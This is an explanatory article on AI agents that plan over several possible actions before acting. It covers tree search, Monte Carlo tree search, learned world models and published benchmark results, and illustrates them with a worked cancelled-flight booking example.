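# AI assistants that plan over several possible actions before they act: how they work and how to test their reliability

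## From answering messages to choosing among actions

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and answers them or carries them out. Most current assistants run on a large language model, which is trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. In their first years of wide use, assistants were turn-based, meaning that they replied once to each message and did nothing more until the user wrote again. Such an assistant could recommend a flight, but the user had to buy the ticket.

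An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, a browser or a body, and sees their results. People already use agents that run on language models for jobs such as coding, customer service, research and robotics (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026, *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*). An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a job, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. For example, if it enters the wrong date in a search form, it may book the wrong ticket. Such a mistake is harder to ignore than a poor sentence, because the user may have to pay for the ticket.

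People who say that an assistant goes "beyond turn-based" conversation may mean any of four abilities. The assistant may look ahead, working out where an action would lead before taking it, which is what separates a planner from other agents. It may use tools, so that it can click a button or make a payment as well as write. It may act without being asked. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an assistant that notices a $300 price drop on a television the user bought a few weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. It may also keep perceiving between messages, for example by watching an inbox or through the camera in a pair of glasses. An assistant can easily have some of these abilities without the others. A chatbot that works through a user's likely objections before it replies is looking ahead without using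 tools, and a simple price alert can watch a website for weeks without planning anything.

### The cancelled flight

At five in the afternoon an airline cancels a customer's evening flight. Her assistant can read her email and calendar and can use her payment card. One seat remains on a later flight that night, at $400, and the airline does not refund it. The assistant can buy the seat at once. It can place a hold, which costs $20 and reserves the seat for an hour. Or it can ask the customer first whether she still wants to travel, at the risk that somebody else takes the seat before she answers. (All the figures are invented, to make the arithmetic easy to follow.)

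The state is the situation at one moment, including the conversation so far, the cancellation notice, the airline's page, and the balance on the card. An agent usually sees only part of it. For example, the customer may already have decided to take the train, and the agent couldn't learn this from her inbox.

A policy is the rule or model that proposes actions in a given state. In most language agents, the policy is the language model itself, which reads a description of the state and proposes an action. A reactive agent takes the first action it chooses without comparing predicted outcomes. Here it might read the notice, find the seat and buy it. It may then take many more steps, such as checking her in and moving a meeting, and it may be right every time, but it never compares how the purchase and the hold would turn out.

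A planner makes that comparison by building a tree of options. The current state is the root, the possible actions are the branches, and the states they lead to are further nodes with their own branches. One action can lead to several states, because the customer may say yes, say no, or not reply. *Planning for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Muise, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) shows how to limit this branching. When its travel assistant asks "Where are you going?", the planner distinguishes three outcomes: the user names a valid place, no longer wants the trip, or writes something the system cannot recognise. It does not need a branch for every city, since the next step depends only on whether there is a destination. The structures still grow fast. For an assistant that helps an operator inspect a car, seven actions and eight variables produced a graph of 63 nodes and 272 connections.

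To fill in the tree the planner needs a world model, a model that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. It also needs a scorer, the part that gives each option a number. (Research papers call the scorer a value function, a reward model, a verifier or a critic, depending on how it works and where the writers come from.) Suppose the world model puts the chance that the customer still wants to travel at 80%, and the chance that the seat will still be there when she answers at 60%. Suppose too that the scorer counts arriving tonight as worth $1,000 to her. The average results are then:

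- Buy at once: 0.8 × (1,000 − 400) − 0.2 × 400 = $400.
- Ask first, and buy if she says yes and the seat is still there: 0.8 × 0.6 × 600 = $288.
- Hold the seat, ask, and buy if she says yes within the hour: 0.8 × 600 − 20 = $460.

A planner chooses the hold only if it looks far enough ahead. The number of steps it looks ahead is called its horizon. With a horizon of one step, the planner buys the seat, because the hold spends $20 without getting a ticket and asking the customer achieves nothing within that step. The hold is valuable because it keeps the purchase possible two steps later.

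The ranking also depends on guesses. If the airline offers no holds, the assistant must choose between buying and asking, and the better choice depends on how likely the customer is to still want the trip. Buying scores higher only if that chance is above 62.5%. If the world model estimates 80% when the true chance is 50%, the assistant will buy a ticket that it should have asked about, and nothing in the calculation will reveal the error. Averaging also hides the risk of an irreversible action, one whose effects nobody can fully undo. Buying the seat is such an action. Its score of $400 includes a one-in-five chance that the customer loses $400 on a flight she did not want, and she may well feel that the assistant had no right to take that risk with her money.

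After scoring the options, the planner commits only to the first action, which here is placing the hold. It then observes the result. The airline's page might now show that the hold lasts twenty minutes instead of an hour. This new state becomes the root of a new tree, in which phoning the customer may score higher than emailing her. An agent may repeat this cycle of proposing, predicting, scoring, committing, observing and replanning at every step of a job.

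### Where the idea comes from

Planning of this kind is much older than language models. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published STRIPS, a formalism that describes a situation as a set of facts, and an action by its preconditions and effects. Kane (2021), in *Management of Open-Domain Dialogue for Virtual Conversational Agents*, gives the rule for applying an action *o* to a state *s* that meets its preconditions:

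succ(*o*, *s*) = (*s* \ eff⁻(*o*)) ∪ eff⁺(*o*)

An action removes the facts it makes false, eff⁻, and adds the facts it makes true, eff⁺. If the state does not meet the action's preconditions, nothing changes. Placing the hold requires the fact "the seat is free", removes it, and adds "the seat is on hold for the customer". These rules are a small world model that a programmer writes by hand, and it is exact as long as the world behaves as the rules describe. A typical STRIPS planner works backwards from the goal. It finds an action that would achieve the goal, takes that action's unmet preconditions as new goals, and repeats this until it reaches the present state.

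Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault applied this to conversation in 1979. They treated utterances as actions, such as requesting and informing, and included each speaker's beliefs and wants in the state. A remark like "It is cold in here" can then be a step in a plan to get the window shut. The listener has to recover that plan, and James Allen and Perrault published a procedure for doing so in 1980. As Kane describes it, the procedure keeps a set of partial plans, each with a rating that starts at 1. It lowers a plan's rating if the plan contains an action whose preconditions are false, and at every step it develops the highest-rated plan further. So a dialogue procedure already had search and a scorer more than forty years ago, but people had to write its facts and rules anew for each subject.

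Most commercial chatbots did not use a planner. In 2019 Muise and colleagues, most of them at IBM, reported that designers still had to write out a conversation by hand, as a tree of questions and replies, whenever it went beyond collecting a fixed set of details. They proposed that the designer describe only the actions and the goal, and have a planner generate the tree. They preferred this to training a model on example conversations because a business has to be able to verify what its assistant will do, which is still a concern.

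Lookahead had its most famous successes in games. In 1950 Claude Shannon proposed that a chess machine should look several moves ahead and score the positions it would reach. IBM's Deep Blue used a much larger search of that kind to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, using a learned policy to propose moves and a learned value function to help score positions. Board games suit this method unusually well because the rules fix what each move does, both players see the whole board, and a program can try out millions of continuations before making a move. An assistant dealing with the cancelled flight has no such rules for the airline's website, and it can't see much of what matters to the customer.

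An agent outside games therefore has to learn its world model. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this central to his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which describes two modes of acting. In the first, a policy goes straight from perception to action. In the second, the system proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the results, and a cost module scores them. The system adjusts the sequence to make the predicted cost as low as it can, carries out the beginning of the sequence, and then plans again.

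Cohen and Boutilier (2023), two researchers at Google, pointed out in *Using reinforcement learning for dynamic planning in open-ended conversations* that language models typically learn to give the next best response, whereas a long conversation needs an assistant that looks ahead and changes its plan as it develops. For example, if an assistant starts talking about sharks and the user is not interested, it should move to another animal. Their system did this without a world model. It used a form of Q-learning, a training method in which a model learns from past conversations how well each choice tends to work out in the long run. At each turn, the system used these learned scores to pick from a small set of candidates. Because the scores already account for later turns, the assistant can plan ahead without searching through a tree of possible conversations while the user waits.

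Both designs are in use with language models today. Liu and colleagues describe the Modular Agentic Planner, which Webb and colleagues published in 2025. It uses separate language-model modules to split up the task, propose actions, check for errors, predict the next state, evaluate that state and coordinate the other modules, and it selects an action by tree search. Liu and colleagues compare it with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, in which a single module writes out a long chain of thought before answering. That chain of thought may well include a comparison of options, but no separate module handles comparison or prediction, so an engineer cannot test either one alone.

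### What customers can use in December 2026

Agents for the general public arrived in stages. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (January 2025) presented an agent that typed, clicked and scrolled in its own browser, available as a research preview to Pro subscribers in the United States. By July 2025 OpenAI had merged it into ChatGPT. ChatGPT Work followed a year later. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), it can work on a project for hours by breaking the project into smaller steps. Breaking a job into steps is planning in the everyday sense, but an agent can do it without comparing one set of steps with another.

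In September 2026 Meta and OpenAI each released a personal agent that keeps running when the user is away. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that books travel, fills out forms and negotiates for the user, working on its own cloud computer. Muse continues after the user closes the app and contacts the user when something changes or when it needs approval for a sensitive action, such as sending an email or making a purchase. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Muse launched in the United States on phones and the web, with a version for AI glasses to follow. The app topped the free-app charts in the United States and Canada, and the market intelligence firm Sensor Tower estimated about 2.8 million downloads in the first two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots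 explained*.

OpenAI's agents, called Dots, followed on September 29. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reported that each has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When a Dot has no assigned work, it does what OpenAI calls proactive research, with read-only access, so it cannot send messages or change anything in the user's apps. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026) describes three settings that let users choose which actions a Dot may take alone, which need approval, and which it may not take at all. The Indian Express noted that the agents stumbled a few times in the live demonstration.

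On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots to its $20-a-month Plus plan. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that Plus subscribers outside the United States also have access, and that the update shows what a Dot is doing, what it is watching and what it has finished, and lets users stop tasks. OpenAI gave no date for free accounts. Besides Muse, competitors named by The Indian Express at the September launch included Instinct, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot and Microsoft's Autopilot.

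None of this establishes that Muse or a Dot plans the way the agent in the flight example does. Meta's announcement describes what Muse can do and how its permissions work, but it does not mention tree search. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* gives the clearest example of a Dot handling several options. Asked about dinner, a Dot can fill carts at several delivery services, estimate the taxes and tip for each, and send the user the comparison. The agent proposes and predicts, and the user scores the options and commits to one. The approval rules also apply at the point of commitment, whatever reasoning came before. With the cancelled flight, Muse would have to ask before it bought the seat, however highly it rated the purchase. That protects the customer from an unwanted $400 ticket, but she may lose the seat if she is asleep.

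Companies can also buy agents to serve their own customers. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a business product with agents that answer questions, resolve issues, take approved actions in company systems and escalate. OpenAI's pitch was that agents have already been shown to work, and that the difficulty now is "making them reliable enough to do high-value work in production".

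## Proposing options and searching among them

The flight example began with a list of options: buy the seat, hold it, or ask the customer. In a real agent, the language model has to write the options itself. A search procedure then has to decide which ones to examine further, because predicting and scoring each one takes time and money.

### Where the options come from

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program that runs it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Running the same request several times can therefore give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws an unlikely token. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) used this randomness to give a web agent several actions to choose from. At every step, their program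 sampled 20 outputs, each with some reasoning and an action, and kept the five most frequent actions.

Counting removes exact duplicates, but not different wordings of the same action, such as "place a hold" and "reserve the seat for an hour". Models also repeat themselves often. In *SYMPHONY*, Zhu, Tang and Yue (2026) had a planner generate four options at a time on simple programming problems. The four options were all different less than 20% of the time when one small model wrote them, but more than 80% of the time when three models from different developers shared the work. The planner also solved more problems with the three models. Changing the temperature helped very little.

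A remedy that takes less compute is to ask one model for a list. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Tree of Thoughts* that separate samples work well when each option is long, such as a paragraph, because long texts differ anyway. For options of a word or a line, they had the model write several in one reply, so that it generated each option with the earlier ones in context. The flight assistant's options are short, so a list would suit it better.

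The program can then drop actions that the page does not allow or that the user has forbidden. Koh and colleagues suggest using a rule or a classifier to keep actions such as placing an order out of the search.

A planner can't choose an option that never reaches its list, however good the rest of the planner is. Suppose the airline mentions the hold only in small print, and the model proposes it in 5% of samples. The chance that *N* independent samples all miss it is (1 − 0.05)^*N*, about 77% for five samples and 36% for twenty. Even if the hold appears once in twenty samples, a rule that keeps the five most frequent actions will drop it when five others appear more often. The planner then correctly calculates that buying, worth $400, is better than asking, worth $288, and buys the seat without considering the hold, worth $460.

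Yao and colleagues tested how much the proposals matter by using different models to propose and score options in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With GPT-4 doing both jobs, the system solved 74% of the puzzles. Using the weaker GPT-3.5 to score lowered this to 64%, while using it to propose lowered it to 31%, so the quality of the proposals mattered much more than the quality of the scores, at least in this puzzle.

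### From best-of-N to best-first search

Best-of-*N* is the simplest way to use a set of options. The agent samples *N* options, scores each, and takes the highest-scoring one. An option may be a single action or a complete attempt at the job. The samples can run in parallel, which makes the method fast, but the agent can't use what it learns in one attempt to improve another. If the airline's site rejects the customer's saved card, all *N* attempts may try the same card. Complete attempts cause a worse problem when they are carried out for real rather than simulated, because the agent has to finish each one before scoring it and may have bought several tickets by then.

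Breadth-first search goes through the tree one level at a time. It tries every option at the root, scores the resulting states, and moves on to the options that follow from them. The number of states grows too fast to keep them all, so most language systems keep only the best few at each level, a variant called beam search. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) defines the step from one level to the next as:

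F(*t* + 1) = the *K* highest-scoring states among all successors of the states in F(*t*)

F is the frontier, the set of states from which the search can continue. A successor is a state that one more action can reach. A small *K* saves money but can discard a good plan early. If the scorer counts only what the agent has gained so far, a beam of two drops the hold after the first level, as does a planner with a one-step horizon.

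Depth-first search follows a single branch until it succeeds or looks hopeless, then backs up to the last state with untried options. It needs little memory, but it can use most of its search budget exploring what follows from a bad first choice.

Best-first search keeps every unexplored state in one list, ordered by score, and always continues from the top. If the purchase looks bad after two steps, for example because the payment page adds a $90 fee, the search can go straight back to the hold. The search depends heavily on the scorer, because a state with a mistakenly low score may never reach the top.

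### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, treats every score as an estimate that improves with repeated visits. AlphaGo used it. It repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the procedure picks a branch by a fixed rule, then picks again at the next node, until it reaches a node that it has not yet expanded.
2. Expansion. It adds one or more new actions at that node.
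3. Simulation. It continues from a new node to an end point and records the return, a number for how well things went. The agent may imagine this rollout with a world model or really carry it out, and some systems replace it with an estimate from the scorer.
4. Backup. It goes back along the path to the root, adds one visit to each node, and updates each node's average return.

The agent's final choice is usually the action at the root with the most visits, though some systems take the one with the highest average.

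The usual selection rule is the upper confidence bound:

UCB = Q + c·√(ln N / n)

*Q* is the option's average return so far, *n* is the number of visits to that option, *N* is the number of visits to its parent, and *c* is a constant the engineers set. *Q* is higher for options that have done well. The square root is a bonus for options the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as the search visits them more.

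Suppose the flight assistant has made ten visits in all, with c = 1 and returns that run from 0 to 1:

| Option | Visits (*n*) | Average return (Q) | Bonus | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 5 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Hold | 3 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| Ask | 2 | 0.4 | 1.07 | 1.47 |

The search next tries asking the customer, although that option has the lowest average. Suppose that in this rollout the customer answers at once and the seat is still there, for a return of 1. The average for asking rises to (2 × 0.4 + 1) / 3 = 0.6. Its UCB is now 1.49, still the highest, so the search tries it again. If somebody else takes the seat this time and the return is 0, the average falls to 0.45 and the UCB to 1.24, and the search tries the hold next.

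The option the search explores next is often not the one the agent would commit to. If the budget had run out after the eleventh visit, buying would have had five visits and an average of 0.6, and the agent would have bought the seat. The full calculation favoured the hold, but a dozen visits are too few to show this reliably.

Near-duplicate options also distort the visit counts. Suppose the model had worded the hold in two ways, and the search had visited one wording twice and the other once, with an average of 0.5 for each. The wording with a single visit would get a bonus of 1.52 and a UCB of 2.02, far above every other option. The search would therefore visit it next, even though the earlier visits to both wordings had already provided most of the same information. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) replaces the separate counts with learned ones that are similar for similar branches.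 This method outperformed strong versions of ordinary MCTS on mathematics with tools and on search tasks.

Neither beam search nor MCTS is always more efficient. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) found that MCTS generated fewer tokens than beam search at slightly higher accuracy. The difference in tokens grew when the search could stop at the first good solution, because beam search had already generated its other candidates by then. But *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026) notes that servers run language models most efficiently in large batches that advance together, while MCTS rollouts start and finish at different times. Both methods also have to return to earlier states. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that neither could run on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line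 tasks, because every command changes the machine and its state could not be copied partway through.

### The first language agents with a search procedure

Tree of Thoughts, which appeared in May 2023, searches over pieces of reasoning. In the Game of 24, each step is one equation that leaves fewer numbers to combine. GPT-4 proposes several equations and rates the chance of reaching 24 with the remaining numbers as sure, maybe or impossible. A breadth-first search then keeps the best five candidates. On 100 fairly hard puzzles, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 4% when it reasoned step by step, 45% when the search kept one candidate per level, and 74% when it kept five. About 60% of the step-by-step attempts had already failed after the first equation, and a model that writes straight through to an answer can't go back and change it. On small crosswords, a depth-first search filled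 in 60% of the words correctly, but only 20% without backtracking.

All this took place in text, where a wrong step wastes only tokens. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to agents that use tools. The system, LATS, runs MCTS with the UCB rule. It typically samples five actions at a node, carries them out, and scores the results partly by the model's own judgement and partly by how often the model proposed the same action. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note about what went wrong, and LATS includes the note in the prompt for later attempts.

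On 100 questions that each required facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, GPT-3.5 answered 32% correctly as a reactive agent and 63% with LATS. It reached 38% with 50 tries and no tree, and LATS reached 42% with depth-first search in place of MCTS. In a simulated shop with more than a million products, LATS raised the share of purchases that met every requirement from 28% to 38%. The question-answering scores overstate how well all of these methods would work for a customer, because the test environment let the agent check whether each answer was right and keep trying until it was, and a customer's assistant can't do that. LATS also used a lot of tokens, about 173,000 on average for each successful answer.

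In 2024, Koh and colleagues applied search to realistic websites, including working copies of a shop, a forum and a classifieds site. Their best-first search takes the most promising state from its list, scores it, gets five candidate actions from the model, and carries out each one. The resulting states go onto the list with their parent's score, because scoring them immediately would mean moving back and forth between states many more times. The search stops when it finds a state that looks like success or has examined 20 states, and the agent then goes to the best state it found. To return to an earlier page, the program resets the site and repeats the actions that led there.

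With this search, a GPT-4o agent's success rate rose from 18.9% to 26.4% on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 tasks of WebArena. In one task, the agent had to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, it added one, went back to the home page and got lost. With search, it abandoned the paths that failed and found the second item. The relative gain was largest on tasks that take a person four to nine actions.

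The search could use up to 20 times as many model calls, and better engineering of how an agent reads pages and acts worked better. AgentOccam reached 43.1% on WebArena this way, without any search. The search method also could not run unchanged on a live airline site, because trying out the purchase would charge the customer $400.

### Models that run their own search

In LATS and the other early systems, a fixed program selects which branch to work on next, and the model only proposes and scores options. In more recent systems, the model makes part or all of that selection.

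*TreeSeeker* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea behind UCB using ratings expressed in words. Its agent answers hard questions by searching the web. In each round, the model considers three moves: continue a promising branch, try an uncertain alternative, or drop a weak branch and return to an earlier point. It rates each move low, medium or high for value, uncertainty and risk. The program converts each rating to 0, 1 or 2 and picks the move with the highest value plus uncertainty minus risk. The system scored 56.3 on XBench-DeepSearch, a set of such questions. Its score fell by 4.3 points without the ratings and by 8.3 points without the ability to branch and return.

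*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta in which one model alternates between two roles, without using scores or rules. As Reflection, the model is given the task and a short summary card for every saved state. It picks a state to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there. As Execution, it is given only the path that led to that state, and it works with its ordinary tools until it saves a new state or proposes a solution, which Reflection then accepts or sends back. For the cancelled flight, one card might read "Seat on hold until 18:10, customer has not replied" and another "Saved payment card rejected". Reflection could go back to the hold and instruct Execution to phone the customer. Execution's prompt would not include the details of the failed payment.

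The model learned this by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers and penalized faulty tool calls and work outside the model's instruction, but did not reward any particular shape of tree. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions with a fixed collection of documents, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 48.8%, compared with 41.5% for the same model trained as an ordinary agent with one continuous history. The two were almost level on questions that an ordinary agent nearly always answers correctly. On questions that it never answered, the ordinary agent scored 3.9% and TreeFlex 13.4%.

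Giving the ordinary agent nearly eight times as much room for its history improved its score by only 1.2 points, so it was not simply short of space. More branching did not explain the gain either. Li and colleagues trained seven versions with different settings, and by the end of training the share of searches with any branching ranged from 44% to 83%. Accuracy stayed between 44.2% and 48.8%, with no clear link to how much the versions branched.

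A reasoning model can also search inside its own chain of thought, without a separate program to keep track of the search. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed search trees from what models wrote while playing a game. Models that searched more tended to win more. The clearest evidence comes from running the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, at two levels of reasoning effort. At the higher level, it built larger trees and won more often. The models' planning was still short-sighted.

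*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers some theory of how a model could learn to search without seeing examples of search. It studies a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, in a hidden tree with a goal at the end of one branch. At each node the transformer learns only whether it has reached an inner node, a dead end or the goal. It can move down to a child or back up. It gets a reward only at the goal, and repeating a move ends the attempt.

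They first showed that two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pick out relevant earlier input, are enough for depth-first search. One head tracks the moves already tried at the current node, and the other detects failure and triggers backtracking. They then proved that reinforcement learning produces the same mechanism. On trees one level deep, the network learns to leave a dead end and avoid repeating a move. On trees two levels deep, it learns to back out of a node once it has tried everything below. It then succeeds on deeper trees it never trained on. If the goal is more likely to be in some branches and later rewards count for less, it learns to try those branches first.

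The proof applies to a much simplified network in a world where every dead end is labeled. An airline's website doesn't label them, and an agent may wait a long time for a customer's reply before it can tell that a branch has failed.

### Does an outside search still help models that reason at length?

If a model already compares alternatives in its chain of thought, an outside search may only repeat that work while using more computation. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) lists heavy computation as one of the two main obstacles for tree search, and notes that strong models make it worse by overthinking simple questions. Much of the branching is unnecessary. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) added a quick check before each step of three existing search methods, so that they branched only when the check called for it. On two sets of mathematics problems, this cut tokens, model calls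 and running time by 75–85%, often with little or no loss of accuracy.

The benefit can also shrink as models improve. Zhou and colleagues compared LATS with Reflexion, a simpler method that retries after written feedback, on a set of programming problems called HumanEval. LATS scored 15.7 points higher with GPT-3.5 but only 1.7 points higher with GPT-4. Reflexion with GPT-4 already solved 91% of the problems, which left little room for improvement.

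The argument for using an outside search is that a chain of thought has limits. A model can't learn that the airline's hold lasts only twenty minutes by reasoning about the website; it has to open the page. An outside program can also save an earlier state exactly and restore it hours later, while a model working from one long history has to reconstruct that state from a record that includes everything it has tried since.

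A fair test gives both sides the same resources, since almost any method improves if it may use ten times as many calls. Few published comparisons do this. These come closest:

| Test | Tree search | Alternative | Cost, search against alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, GPT-4 (Yao and colleagues) | 74% | 49%, best of 100 attempts | 5,500 against 6,700 generated tokens |
| VisualWebArena, 200 tasks, GPT-4o (Koh and colleagues) | 32% | 30%, best of 7 attempts | Roughly equal computing |
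| BrowseComp-Plus, 4-billion-parameter model (Li and colleagues) | 48.8% | 44.0%, majority vote of 5 attempts | 30.4 against 27.0 document searches and reads |
| SWE-bench Verified, 9-billion-parameter reasoning model (Li and colleagues) | 51.1% | 49.5%, agent that delegates small steps | 24.8 against 21.9 minutes |

The Game of 24 shows the largest gap, even though the alternative got credit if any of its 100 attempts was right. But the GPT-4 of 2023 had no training in long reasoning, and an early mistake in this puzzle is unusually hard to recover from. On VisualWebArena, the two-point gap is four tasks out of 200, which could easily be chance. Search did pull ahead there when it could examine 20 states, reaching 37%, while further complete attempts had almost stopped helping. This is evidence that search makes better use of a large budget, but not of a small one. On BrowseComp-Plus, the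 two methods used similar numbers of document searches and reads, but TreeFlex generated about a third more text.

Only the model in the last row reasons at length before it acts. The task is to repair real software, and TreeFlex's rival is FoldAgent, which hands subtasks to temporary branches and gets reports back but cannot resume a branch later. With its original instructions, FoldAgent almost never delegated and solved 31.7% of the tasks. When Li and colleagues told it to delegate the repair in small steps, its score rose to 49.5%, almost level with TreeFlex's. Most of the apparent advantage of TreeFlex's search tree had therefore come from FoldAgent's poor original prompt.

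Further training widened the gap again. TreeFlex rose to 54.9%, at 29.3 minutes per attempt, while FoldAgent with the new instructions fell to 45.2%, at 10 minutes. Part of that fall came from how FoldAgent was trained. Training rewarded it only when it formally declared the job finished, but the final test graded the repair either way. A fairer comparison is with FoldAgent's 49.5% before training, which leaves TreeFlex 5.4 points ahead but taking about a third more time. As TreeFlex improved, the share of its attempts that returned to an earlier state fell from 43% to 12%. The training seems to have improved the model's work along each path more than its exploration of alternatives.

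There is little evidence that an outside search helps a model that already reasons at length. A fixed formula for choosing branches probably adds little to such a model. Saving states and giving each attempt a clean history looks more useful, especially on long jobs where the agent can check its results, for example by running a program's tests. But the evidence for this also comes from small models, and Li and colleagues trained each version only once. A company that wants to add a search tree to a much larger model would therefore have to repeat the comparison on its own tasks at equal cost.

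## Predicting what each action would do

Koh and colleagues' web agent found out what an action does by carrying it out, which works only on a site that the researchers can reset. A planner with a world model instead predicts the result of each candidate action and carries out only the one it chooses.

Engineers know the loop of predicting, scoring, acting and replanning as model predictive control, and they used it in industry decades before language models existed. If *o* is what the agent currently observes and sim is the world model's prediction, the rule is:

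chosen action = the action *a* with the highest score(sim(*o*, *a*))

In the cancelled flight example, the world model might predict that buying leads to a confirmation page and a $400 charge, and that placing the hold leads to a one-hour reservation and a $20 charge.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, distinguishes this use from checking an action the agent has already proposed. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) combines the two. Its agent simulates each candidate and, if the predicted results look wrong, uses them as feedback to write better candidates. For example, if the model predicted that the airline would reject the saved card, the agent could propose changing the card first.

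### WebDreamer

WebDreamer, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, applies the loop to websites. In its basic form one general-purpose model, GPT-4o, does every job through different prompts:

1. Propose. The model receives the task and a screenshot of the page, and the program samples several possible actions.
2. Filter. The model drops actions that are very unlikely to help, and keeps at least one.
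3. Predict. For each remaining action, the model writes a short description of what would change on the page. To look further ahead, it imagines a next action on the predicted page and predicts again.
4. Score. The model judges whether each imagined sequence completes the task (1), is on the right track (0.5) or is wrong (0). The program averages this over several imagined sequences and several judgements.
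5. Act. The program executes the action with the highest average, takes a new screenshot and returns to the first step. It stops when the model declares the task finished, when it reaches the step limit, or when the agent has repeated an action more than three times.

Gu and colleagues compared this with a reactive agent and with Koh and colleagues' tree search on 233 VisualWebArena tasks. All three used GPT-4o. The times and action counts below come from one of the three sites, a page of classified ads:

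| Method | Tasks solved | Time per task | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 17.6% | 68 seconds | 3.4 |
| Tree search on live pages | 26.2% | 749 seconds | 9.9 |
| WebDreamer | about 23% | 184 seconds | 4.1 |

(The paper gives both 23.2% and 23.6% for WebDreamer, a difference of one task.) Simulation achieved about two thirds of tree search's improvement in a quarter of the time. It also helped on real websites, where tree search could not run. On 100 tasks from a set called Online-Mind2Web, success rose from 26% to 37%. On another 104 real-website tasks, it rose from 20.2% to 25.0%, a gain of only five tasks.

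These figures are dated because GPT-4o is an old model, but one of the experiments still matters for anybody building a planner. WebDreamer's gain might have come simply from considering several actions before picking one, so Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the scorer rate each proposed action directly. On the shopping tasks, this version did slightly better than the reactive agent and clearly worse than the full system, so the predictions helped. Removing the filter also lowered the score, because simulating irrelevant actions gave the scorer more chances to pick one.

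The predictions have to be good, however. When a small open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, made them, WebDreamer solved 17.2% of the VisualWebArena tasks, slightly fewer than the agent with no planning. Gu and colleagues then trained that model on 3.1 million examples. To make the examples, a program clicked and typed on pages at more than a million web addresses, and a larger model described what changed after each action. With the trained version, Dreamer-7B, WebDreamer solved 21.9% of the tasks. On Online-Mind2Web it solved 35%, almost as many as the 37% it solved with GPT-4o.

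### Why looking further ahead made things worse

WebDreamer can look any number of steps ahead. Gu and colleagues tried one, two and three steps on the Online-Mind2Web tasks. All three settings beat the reactive agent, but looking one step ahead worked best.

Compounding errors explain part of this. If a world model predicts each step correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets three steps in a row right 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time, and ten steps only 35% of the time. Real errors are rarely independent. If they cluster on a few confusing websites, the share of fully correct sequences will be higher than these figures.

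The calculation counts mistakes but leaves out how large they become. A planner that looks several steps ahead uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction, so an early error can grow. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rough limit for states that consist of numbers, such as the position of a robot arm:

error after *H* steps ≲ ε · *L*^*H* / (*L* − 1)

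Here, ε is the largest error in a single step, and *L* is the factor by which one step can magnify a small difference between two states. The formula applies when *L* is above 1. With *L* = 2, the error can reach about 8ε after three steps and 64ε after six. If *L* is below 1, small differences shrink with each step and the error stays limited.

A false statement about a web page can persist through later predictions. Suppose the world model predicts that an airline will hold a seat for an hour, when the hold really lasts twenty minutes. It may then predict that the customer replies after forty minutes and that the assistant buys the seat. Both later predictions are reasonable if the first is true, but the plan fails because the hold expires before the customer replies.

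*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a direct test of how an error in a predicted state affects later predictions. The researchers planted a made-up fact in the predicted state and followed it over later steps. A model that fed each prediction into the next one kept the false fact. The fact's effect faded in a model that worked out the later state by reasoning, without reusing its own predicted states. The second approach was also more accurate over many steps, with the same underlying model, data and training method.

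Other remedies include planning fewer steps ahead and comparing predictions from several world models, with disagreement treated as a warning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews such methods and concludes that they help but don't eliminate the problem.

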